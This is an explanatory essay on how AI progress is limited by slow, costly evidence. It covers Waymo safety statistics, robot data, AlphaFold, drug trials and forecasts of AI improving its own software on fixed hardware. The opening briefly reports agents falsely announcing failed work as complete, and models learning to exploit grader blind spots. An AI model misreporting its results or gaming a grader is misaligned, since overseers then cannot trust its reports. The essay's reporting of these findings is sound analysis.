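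Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. Newer models may also do better, although one experiment failed in much the same way when repeated with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents also judge their own work poorly in other settings. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which 641 of 849 failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete.

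METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long the tasks it can complete take people. In the original series, horizons doubled every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer tasks and some that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

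Data from inside AI companies suggests that benchmark skill carries over only partly to ordinary research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the time horizons that OpenAI and Google had observed in their own work with estimates based on benchmarks. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from errors in converting models' general capability scores into time horizons. It is also unclear how much of the gap arises because real tasks lack automatic checks, since they are messier than benchmarks in other ways too.

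There is some evidence of transfer in the other direction. *Absolute Zero*'s model got better at mathematics by practising on programs, though results in both can be checked. Kirgis and colleagues' agents applied their engineering skill to an open-ended project, though they wasted it on weak experiments. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude's suggestions beat the researchers' unhelpful choices more often with each model. This suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, although another copy of Claude did the scoring. Proofs also take more judgement than the final check suggests. OpenAI's model chose for itself which additional equation to construct for local smoothing, and a working proof confirms that such a choice was good. A model deciding which conjecture is worth proving doesn't get this feedback.

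On this evidence, training on checkable tasks improves open-ended work somewhat, but much less than it improves the checkable tasks, and mostly in the parts that resemble engineering. Developers can try to extend the gains by having another model score open-ended work against criteria that experts wrote. But a model trained this way learns whatever raises the score, including faults the grader misses, so people still have to check that higher scores reflect better work.

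Checking AI-written papers is much slower than scoring games of Go. AlphaGo Zero's games produced about 19 results a second, whereas Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers because an expert on each paper's exact question needed several days to grade it properly. Faster chips would have let the AI agents finish their papers sooner, but wouldn't have sped up the reviews.

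## Knowledge that must be collected in the physical world

A computer can produce the results of games and proofs as fast as it can calculate. Other knowledge comes only from events in the physical world, which may be slow, expensive or rare. Fatal car crashes, for example, are rare. In the United States in 2013, one person died for about every 92 million miles driven, so a company has to test self-driving cars over a very long distance to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

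### How far a driverless car has to go

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated that distance. They started from the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or *F* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. If every mile carries the same independent risk, a car with this rate has a probability of (1 − *F*)^*n* of driving *n* miles without a death. To be 95% confident that a car's rate is no higher than *F*, one needs a distance so long that a car with rate *F* would have only a 5% chance of completing it without a death:

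$$(1-F)^n = 0.05, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3.0}{F} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year and need about 12.5 years.

The figure of 275 million miles applies only if nobody dies. If someone does, the cars have to drive further, though the death doesn't prove that they are worse than human drivers. The table comes from a more general formula that allows for some deaths.

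| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Passing this test would show only that the cars are no more dangerous than people. Estimating their death rate to within 20% requires observing (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths, because halving the relative error takes four times as many deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement, a trial needs about 11 billion miles if the cars are 20% safer than people, and 215 billion if they are only 5% safer.

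Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they take far less driving to measure. Kalra and Paddock used a human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. If a car drove 3.9 million miles without injuring anyone, that would show with 95% confidence that its injury rate was no higher than the human rate. Demonstrating a 20% improvement would probably take 161 million miles.

Neither faster computers nor more cars shorten these distances, but more cars cover them sooner, and cars don't have to coordinate with one another as Brooks's programmers did. But the company has to put thousands of cars on public roads before it has the evidence that they are safe enough to be there.

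### Waymo's record

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has now driven about that far. According to Waymo's safety data, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, nearly 90% of them around Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. According to Waymo (2026), the total three months earlier was more than 220 million. At about four million miles a week, the rate Waymo gave earlier in the year, the cars would have passed 275 million in the first week of July.

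That doesn't mean they passed RAND's test, because the number of miles required depends on which deaths count. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed Waymo's reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that had injured someone or set off an airbag. In one, a motorcyclist hit a turning Waymo from behind, landed in front of another car and died. If every death in a crash involving a Waymo counts, RAND's target rises to at least 435 million miles.

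Counting that way is unfair to Waymo, though. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one in 100. The human figure of 1.09 is like the first rate because it divides all deaths by all miles. Waymo's tally is like the second because it counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars. Human drivers are involved in fatal crashes at a higher rate than 1.09, so 435 million miles is probably too strict a target. The national rate also includes freeways, country roads and snow, whereas Waymo has mostly driven on city streets in warm places.

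Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths. At four million miles a week, driving 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years. A larger fleet could shorten that considerably, but the pace was fairly steady in the first half of 2026, at about 50 million miles a quarter.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for people driving in the same areas. That is roughly 180 crashes instead of more than 1,000. They had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, or about three instead of 58.

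Waymo chose how to compare its cars with human drivers, and one of its choices noticeably favors its cars. Because people don't report every injury crash to the police, Waymo raised the human crash rate to allow for an estimated 32% that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. But Waymo made no adjustment for crashes that set off an airbag, and these also fell by 82%. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, reports 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS found no improvement in total crashes in Austin, but the sample there was small.

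The crash reports fit these figures. Of the 78 serious crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, 48 happened when another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were usually too cautious, stopping in a bad place or for too long.

### A car that keeps changing

RAND's formula assumes a fixed death rate, but Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that these changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. A strict tester would restart the count after every important change. At four million miles a week, each count would take 69 weeks, and Waymo would have changed the software again long before the count finished.

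Waymo replies that researchers commonly pool different versions of a safety technology, and that dividing the miles into smaller periods would leave too few crashes in each to compare. It adds that most of its miles are recent. These points reasonably defend the claim that Waymo's cars have been safer than people so far. They give less support to the claim that the next version will be safer too, which Waymo tries to establish separately by testing each release before using it.

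A good overall record can hide a particular fault, as Waymo's trouble with freeway construction shows. Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025. Its cars drove into closed construction zones six times in Phoenix in April 2026 and seven times in a single day around San Francisco in May, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the zones or had given priority to avoiding other hazards. The resulting recall covered 3,871 vehicles, according to FOX Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*.

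Waymo paused its freeway service, made corrections and gradually resumed from late July. On 5 November three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on freeways. The department's reason, quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, was that the cars had repeatedly driven into zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere, though its taxis continued on city streets. Waymo says the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

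Waymo could hardly have foreseen this from its 271 million miles of driving. The company leaves freeways out of its comparison with human drivers because it has driven too few miles on them, and crash statistics don't include a car that enters a closure without hitting anything. The cars also drove most of those miles in situations they had already met many times.

RAND's arithmetic applies to rare situations as well as rare crashes. To be 95% confident that a car wrongly enters fewer than one freeway closure in 1,000, a tester has to see it handle about 3,000 closures correctly in a row. Waymo had about three months between resuming the service and the November failures, and driving faster would not be enough for its cars to encounter 3,000 closures.

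Fixing one rare failure can also cause another. In 2023 a car from Waymo's competitor Cruise hit a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. According to Understanding AI, Waymo's engineers probably studied this case and may have made their cars more reluctant to move after a crash. In November 2025 a teenager got out of a moving Waymo in Arizona, and the car ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Somebody could have anticipated both situations, but there are far too many equally unlikely ones for anyone to list them all.

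### What simulation adds

A simulator can repeat a rare situation thousands of times overnight, and faster computers increase the number of repetitions. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced each human driver with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. On real roads, Waymo would have had to drive many millions of miles to face that many potentially fatal conflicts.

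The result is good evidence that the software would avoid many of the crashes that people cause. It can't show how many new kinds of crash the software would introduce, because the reconstructions were based on human mistakes. Attentive human drivers seldom follow one another into a closed construction zone, so a set of human crashes would contain few examples of this.

Engineers can add road closures to a simulator once they know that closures are a problem. To estimate deaths per mile from the results, however, they also need to know how often each situation occurs and how people nearby would react. If the simulator models these incorrectly, its estimate may be precise but will not match real roads, and engineers need data from real driving to correct it.

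Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing road tests with simulation and warned that some uncertainty would remain when the cars went on sale. They suggested pilot services and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in. California has in effect done this by letting Waymo's taxis operate and restricting them when they fail. This approach provides evidence sooner but exposes the public to some risk.

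### Robots and the 100,000-year gap

Waymo's cars collect data while they earn fares. Most robots that handle objects can't do this yet because they aren't useful enough for anyone to pay for their work. In *Good old-fashioned engineering can close the 100,000-year "data gap" in robotics* (*Science Robotics*, 2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that one person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Robots had nothing close to that much experience to learn from.

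The estimate can be checked against reading speed. A person who reads 240 words a minute without a break would read about 12.6 trillion words, or 17 trillion tokens, in 100,000 years. That is between the sizes of the training sets of Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Robots can't get the physical experience they need from the web, because neither text nor a video of someone washing a glass records how hard to grip it. People usually collect this data by operating a robot by remote control, so eight hours of one person's work yields at most eight hours of data.

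Companies that collect robot data think they can collect much more. In *GEN-0* (2025), the start-up Generalist AI reported 270,000 hours of people and robots handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces, and said it was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, it would have added about half a million hours during 2026. Goldberg's 100,000 years are 877 million hours, which would take almost 1,700 years to collect at the same rate. But if the amount collected each year were double that of the year before, the company would reach the total in the eleventh year. Closing the gap therefore depends mainly on whether somebody will pay for that growth, since each doubling needs about twice as many people, devices and places to work in.

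Generalist AI also reported that its models improved predictably with more data, as language models do. This makes the investment more attractive, but it doesn't show that robots will need as much data as language models did.

Other developers train robots in simulation. In March 2025 the chip company Nvidia said that it had generated the equivalent of 6,500 hours of human demonstrations in 11 hours. It also said that adding them to real data improved a robot model's performance by 40% compared with real data alone. Generating the demonstrations was about 590 times as fast as collecting them from people. At that speed, Nvidia's computers would take about 170 years to produce 877 million hours, and 170 times as many computers would take one year, so faster hardware would help with this method.

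Goldberg accepts that simulation works well for teaching robots to run and do acrobatics but thinks it has worked much less well for teaching them to handle objects. When a robot walks, most of what matters is the movement of its own body, which engineers can model accurately. When it folds a shirt or pushes a plug into a socket, small errors in the simulated friction or stiffness can make a movement fail in reality. Nvidia's result doesn't settle this, because its model still used real data and the company measured the improvement on tasks it chose.

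An hour of handling objects is also probably not comparable with an hour of reading. By age 13, a child who is awake for 14 hours a day has about 66,000 hours of experience, a quarter of what Generalist AI had already collected, and can wash dishes and tie shoelaces. As with language, the 100,000 years partly reflect how inefficiently current models learn. Robot models also commonly start from a model that has already learned from text and pictures, so they don't have to learn from scratch what a cup is.

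Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering, with programmed geometry and physics, until robots are reliable enough to sell. The robots would then collect the data needed to improve them as they worked, as Waymo's cars do. The data could grow quickly once this started, but it would mostly cover the tasks that the first robots happened to do. Sorting parcels, for example, would teach a robot little about caring for a patient.

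### Fifty years of protein structures

Proteins are chains of smaller molecules called amino acids, and each chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Working out a shape by experiment can take months or years. In one common method, researchers grow crystals of the protein and measure how the crystals scatter X-rays. Since 1971, researchers around the world have deposited their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. By 2020 it held about 170,000 structures, and its American operators have estimated that repeating the experiments would cost about $100,000 per structure, or $17 billion in all.

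DeepMind trained AlphaFold on this archive to predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper and colleagues, 2021) reports a blind test on proteins whose structures other scientists had worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold's typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. In 2022 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute released predictions for about 200 million proteins. Laboratories were adding about 14,000 structures a year to the archive, a rate at which 200 million would take about 14,000 years.

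This looks like a clear case of AI removing the limit on collecting knowledge, partly because AlphaFold in effect enlarged its own training set, as the game-playing programs had done. It predicted the structures of about 350,000 proteins that nobody had examined, and DeepMind trained the final version on the more reliable of these predictions along with the real structures.

Evidence also suggests that AlphaFold needed much less of the archive than it used. In *OpenFold* (2024), Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues built an open version of the system and retrained it on smaller samples. With 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the full set, it was almost as accurate as with all of them. If the same is true in other fields, researchers may be able to build similar systems there without first doing fifty years of experiments.

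But even the small sample came from decades of laboratory work, and nobody could have chosen it in 1980. The smaller system also used a second large collection, the sequences of related proteins from many species, which genome laboratories had collected for other purposes. When two positions in a protein touch, evolution often changes them together, so comparing sequences gives strong clues to the protein's shape. DeepMind also needed new experimental structures to test its predictions.

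AlphaFold removed the limit for a question on which people had already collected a great deal of evidence, all in one format and free to use, but it did not show how to do without that evidence. It was also lucky that the same physical rules govern every protein, so a pattern in one often applies to others. It may be much harder to predict one patient's reaction to a drug from another's.

The predictions also vary in quality. When the 200 million were released, the institute rated about 35% as highly accurate and another 45% as good enough for many uses. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger et al., 2023) compared predictions with experimental data and concluded that even confident ones could be wrong in places. Researchers can now often skip the experiment if they need only a protein's approximate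 shape, but not if they need a detail on which a drug depends.

### Drugs, patients and laboratories

Determining a protein's shape is an early step in finding a drug, and the later steps are slower. Of the drugs that AI helped design, one of the furthest along in development is rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose which protein to block and to design a molecule to block it. The work up to choosing a candidate for further testing took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren and colleagues, 2024).

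Insilico had its drug candidate in early 2021. It dosed the first patient in a phase 3 trial, normally the last large test before approval, on 9 September 2026. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. The whole process would have taken between ten and eleven years, of which the AI-assisted design took one and a half. By Amdahl's law, even an instant design would have sped up the whole process by a factor of less than 1.2.

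Insilico had probably already saved some time compared with conventional methods. If the design stage would otherwise have taken four years, AI cut the total from about 13 years to between ten and eleven. Saving two to three years would matter to patients with a fatal disease, but it is a small gain for a technology that can try out millions of molecules in a computer.

Most of the remaining time is spent waiting for patients' bodies to respond. In an earlier trial, 71 patients took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group taking the highest dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group, but each group had fewer than 20 patients, so much of the difference could have been due to chance. The disease gets worse over years, so doctors need to follow more patients for longer to find out whether the drug slows it. Trials in this disease commonly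 last a year for each patient, and recruiting patients also takes time.

AI could still speed up medicine without making any trial shorter. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If AI doubled the success rate by helping companies choose better candidates, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. One drug in phase 3 is little evidence of whether this is happening.

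A shortage of testing seems to affect other sciences too. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that when some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

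The survey is weak evidence that AI caused the backlogs, although that explanation is plausible and fits the growing queues for code review at software companies. Scientists usually have more ideas than they can test, and cuts in funding would also lengthen the list. There is also reason to be cautious about the seven hours, because the programmers in METR's first trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. A growing backlog isn't necessarily bad if scientists can choose the best idea from a longer list.

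Automated laboratories try to speed up the testing itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes one at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks that searched for a cheaper mixture of ingredients for making a protein outside living cells. GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments, Ginkgo's robots carried them out, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds. The best one cut the cost of the protein to $422 a gram, 40% below the previous record of $698.

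A few people with pipettes could not have tested that many mixtures in a reasonable time, so the robots removed a limit set by manual work. GPT-5's contribution is less certain, because an ordinary search program using the same robots might also have found a better mixture. The task also suited automation, because each experiment fitted into a tiny well and an instrument could measure the result. OpenAI tested the method on a single protein, and people still had to handle the ingredients and improve the procedures.

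The robots gained speed by running thousands of reactions in parallel, but each reaction still took hours. Drug companies already test a drug on many patients in parallel, but a trial to show that the drug works for a year still takes at least a year.

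## A model of AI that improves its own software on fixed hardware

Researchers can design, train and test AI software without waiting for patients to respond or for cars to encounter road closures. If AI systems could do all of this research, the supply of skilled people would no longer limit it. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered whether better software could then make progress accelerate even if the stock of computers stayed fixed.

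### Automated researchers

Training a large model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated that the computers needed to train a leading model in early 2025 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years. A laboratory could not expand its human staff this quickly, because a new researcher takes more than twenty years to grow up and train.

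The first AI systems able to do a researcher's whole job might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, though the computing time needed would fall as the software improved.

An improvement that halves the compute each copy of the AI needs lets the same computers run twice as many copies, which can then look for the next improvement. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

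Eth and Davidson illustrate this with automated researchers that each write one paper a month. Suppose the computers can run only one researcher at first, and two papers double efficiency. After two months the computers can run two researchers, and after the second doubling they can run four. If the second and third doublings take 6 and 18 papers, they last 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down. If the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers instead, they last 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, so progress speeds up. The pace stays constant if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

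### The returns parameter r

Eth and Davidson express this with a single number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. A new ability also counts as a doubling if it adds as much to research as running twice as many copies would. If *S* is software efficiency and *E* is all the research done so far, then

$$S \propto E^{r}.$$

To double *S*, researchers must multiply *E* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But twice as many researchers are now doing it. The next doubling therefore takes

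$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\frac{1}{r}-1}$$

times as long as the last. At *r* = 1.2 this is about 0.89, so progress accelerates. At *r* = 0.8 it is about 1.19, so progress slows. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the fifth doubling | Doublings completed in 240 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.59 times | 190 days | 3 |
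| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 60 days | 5 |
| 1.0 | the same | 30 days | 8 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 19 days | 17 |

Seventeen doublings would make software 131,000 times as efficient, and five would make it 32 times as efficient. At *r* = 1.2, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within 275 days, which is impossible because there must be some limit to what a given computer can do. As software approaches that limit, *r* has to fall towards zero. Nobody knows how far away the limit is.

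Progress with *r* below 1 could still be very fast for a while. At *r* = 0.8, software would become 64 times as efficient in under ten months.

### How r was estimated

People already do AI research, so past records give some idea of *r*. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, meaning that efficiency doubled 1.4 times while research effort doubled once. The 90% range was 0.8 to 2.4. The analysis measured effort by the number of researchers.

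Estimates from other kinds of software vary even more. Eth and Davidson cite 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of planning under constraints), 1.6 for how much data reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that search for values to make a logical formula true. For computer chips, a similar calculation gives about 5 to 7, so each doubling of research has improved chips more than any of these kinds of software.

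Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software was between 1 and 4, because the image recognition figure leaves out new abilities and improvements made after the main training. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, where researchers could not count on more computers every year. This lower range includes both acceleration and slowdown.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a follow-up, goes through the adjustments one at a time.

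| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also gives more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods bring further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new scale of hardware to find methods for | 1.7 |
| Researchers use up more of the easy improvements by about 2030 | 1.2 |

Only the starting value of *r* comes directly from data, and that data is about a different kind of AI. The first adjustment doubles *r*, based on small machine learning experiments, which suggest a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. Using 1.7 and leaving the other steps unchanged gives a final *r* of about 1.0, which is on the dividing line. The follow-up's own range is 0.4 to 3.6, so its median of 1.2 is weak evidence about which side of the line the true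 value is on.

### Three years of progress in one

The follow-up simulates what happens after full automation. It assumes that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, each as capable as the researcher but 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much thinking. Software progress would speed up by much less, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work and have to share computers. The assumed speed-up is between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. Software can then improve by a factor between a million and ten thousand trillion before it reaches its limit.

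The simulation gives a roughly 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. These are years of overall progress at recent rates. The simulation assumes that half of recent progress came from extra compute, so three years of progress on fixed hardware requires six years' worth of software improvements.

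The 60% forecast depends heavily on the size of the initial jump, so it is not the probability that progress would keep accelerating. If software progress became eight times as fast and stayed at that speed, one year would bring eight years of software improvements, or four years of overall progress. That would pass the three-year mark even with *r* at exactly 1. The estimate of the initial jump relies partly on a survey of five researchers, whose answers ranged from 2 to 20 times. METR estimated a speed-up of about twofold at Anthropic in October 2026, with people still directing the research.

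Progress also accelerates less in the follow-up than in the simple formula. Doubling the number of AI researchers raises the pace by only about 23%, again because of duplicated work and shared computers. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling of software takes 97% as long as the last, compared with 89% in the simple formula.

Training time may also limit progress, because a new model takes months to train however many researchers are waiting for it. Eth and Davidson reply that laboratories could spend part of each efficiency gain on shorter training. After a 30-fold gain, they could cut training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. When Forethought added this to the simulation, the chances hardly changed. Their reply assumes that a model trained quickly is as good a starting point for the next round of research as one trained slowly.

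### How fast AI software has improved

AI software has improved quickly so far, which makes a high *r* more plausible. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) put many benchmarks on a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same tests. Their main estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that took 36 days to train one year would take six days on the same computers the next year.

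Other estimates vary widely, according to a review by Epoch AI. Ho and others in 2024 and Parker Whitfill and colleagues in 2025 both estimated threefold a year, while an analysis by Scher had a median of sixteenfold. Even the sixfold estimate has a range from 2 to 50, and two other methods in the same paper gave tenfold and twentyfold. The review's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

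Developers also increased training compute over the same years. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If software improved sixfold a year, the combined effect was equivalent to increasing compute 30-fold each year, and software contributed slightly more than half of the gain, measured in doublings. Software's share would be about 40% if it improved threefold a year and about 60% if it improved tenfold. The follow-up's assumption that software contributed half is therefore reasonable.

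Software may have mattered more at Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated their training compute. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said many of them had used far fewer than 10^26.

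If outsiders overestimated the compute used for the newest models but not older ones, they have underestimated software progress. A model that used 10^26 operations when they estimated 4 × 10^26 is four times as efficient as they thought. If they overestimated older models by the same factor, the yearly trend stays the same. Anthropic has the training records that outsiders lack, so Kaplan's statement is good evidence about one company. But Kaplan also described compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, as critics of Eth and Davidson's model would.

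Progress may also have sped up recently. OpenAI published the errors that 13 of its models made in predicting text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the error had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. The faster fall may not be due to software progress alone, because training with more compute also reduces the error.

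### Why the estimates differ

Measuring software progress requires knowing each model's capability, release date and training compute. Companies often keep the compute secret, and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. That leaves few models to compare, so one odd pair can distort the result. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to an implausible 244-million-fold gain in a year.

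The choice of starting model matters for the same reason. One high estimate, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, drew the objection that its result depended largely on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Many people think the developers of those two models used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, later models could match them with much less compute by using methods that other laboratories already had. The estimate may correctly describe how fast the compute needed to catch up falls, which is different from how fast the best methods improve.

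Statistical models use more of the data but need stronger assumptions. Ho and colleagues assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. Whitfill argued that correcting this could change the result a lot in either direction, and might lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

Some gains also rely on compute that the estimates leave out. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. This looks like a gain of more than thirtyfold if the compute used to train the larger model is left out. The estimates may also understate gains, because they mostly miss improvements in reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, for which little compute data is public.

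### Gains that appear only at larger scale

The most serious problem for forecasts is that some improvements hardly help small models but help large ones a great deal. Hans Gundlach and colleagues showed this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training LSTMs and transformers at different sizes. The LSTM is an older design that reads text one token at a time, while the transformer, which is used in current language models, can process many tokens at once. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16.

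The transformer's advantage kept growing as developers used more compute, although nobody had improved the transformer itself. A study that compared new models with old ones would record this as steady software progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports the paper's projection that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, as training runs grew. With compute held at 10^18 operations, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every seven. Even this slower progress came mostly from one change, the switch to the transformer.

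A gain of 155 times over eight years is about 1.9 times a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found similarly modest gains, also at small scale. They trained models with the publicly known methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 operations. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44 times in six years, again about 1.9 times a year.

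The match is partly a coincidence, since only Patel and Han tested improvements in data. Both studies also leave out reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues' figure for 2025 extrapolates a trend from experiments of at most 10^18 operations to models trained with about 100,000 times as many. Still, both results suggest that software progress on a fixed amount of compute may have been much slower than sixfold a year.

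This could either weaken or strengthen a software intelligence explosion. If past gains depended on larger training runs, research on fixed hardware would bring smaller gains. But new methods that nobody has had reason to look for may also become worthwhile on larger computers. If an explosion began with far more compute than laboratories have today, software could improve more than the historical record suggests. Some evidence supports the first effect, but the second is mostly conjecture.

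### The compute objection

The main objection to Eth and Davidson's model is that hardware would limit software progress, because automated researchers would be plentiful and computers scarce. This is the reverse of Lanier's complaint about software.

Often the only way to find out whether a new training method works is to train a model with it. Automated researchers could write the code for thousands of experiments in a day, but a fixed set of computers can run only so many. At first, the researchers would get more out of those computers by choosing better experiments and fixing mistakes before running them. Progress would then slow, because each new improvement takes more experiments to find than the last. Running smaller experiments may not get around this limit. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many changes look good at small scale but not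 at large scale.

How serious this is depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how much a firm changes its mix of two inputs when one becomes cheaper relative to the other. Suppose the price of compute halves while wages stay the same. With an elasticity of 2, a laboratory uses four times as much compute per researcher, and its spending on compute doubles relative to wages. With an elasticity of 0.5, the laboratory can't do much with additional compute unless it also hires more researchers, so it uses only 1.4 times as much compute per researcher, and its spending on compute falls by about 30% relative to wages.

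Similarly, if compute stays scarce and the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is below 1, even an unlimited supply of cheap researchers can raise research output only up to a limit.

At exactly 1 there is no ceiling, but fixed compute still weakens the feedback. If compute and researchers contribute equally, doubling the researchers alone multiplies research effort by √2, or 1.41. This in effect halves *r*. An *r* of 1.2 becomes 0.6, and by the simple formula each doubling takes

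$$2^{\frac{1}{0.6}-1} \approx 1.59$$

times as long as the last. Starting from 30 days, the fifth doubling would take more than six months. Working directly from the two effects gives a milder slowdown. The next doubling needs 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, times as much effort, and twice as many researchers supply 1.41 times as much, so it takes 1.26 times as long. Either way, progress slows with each doubling.

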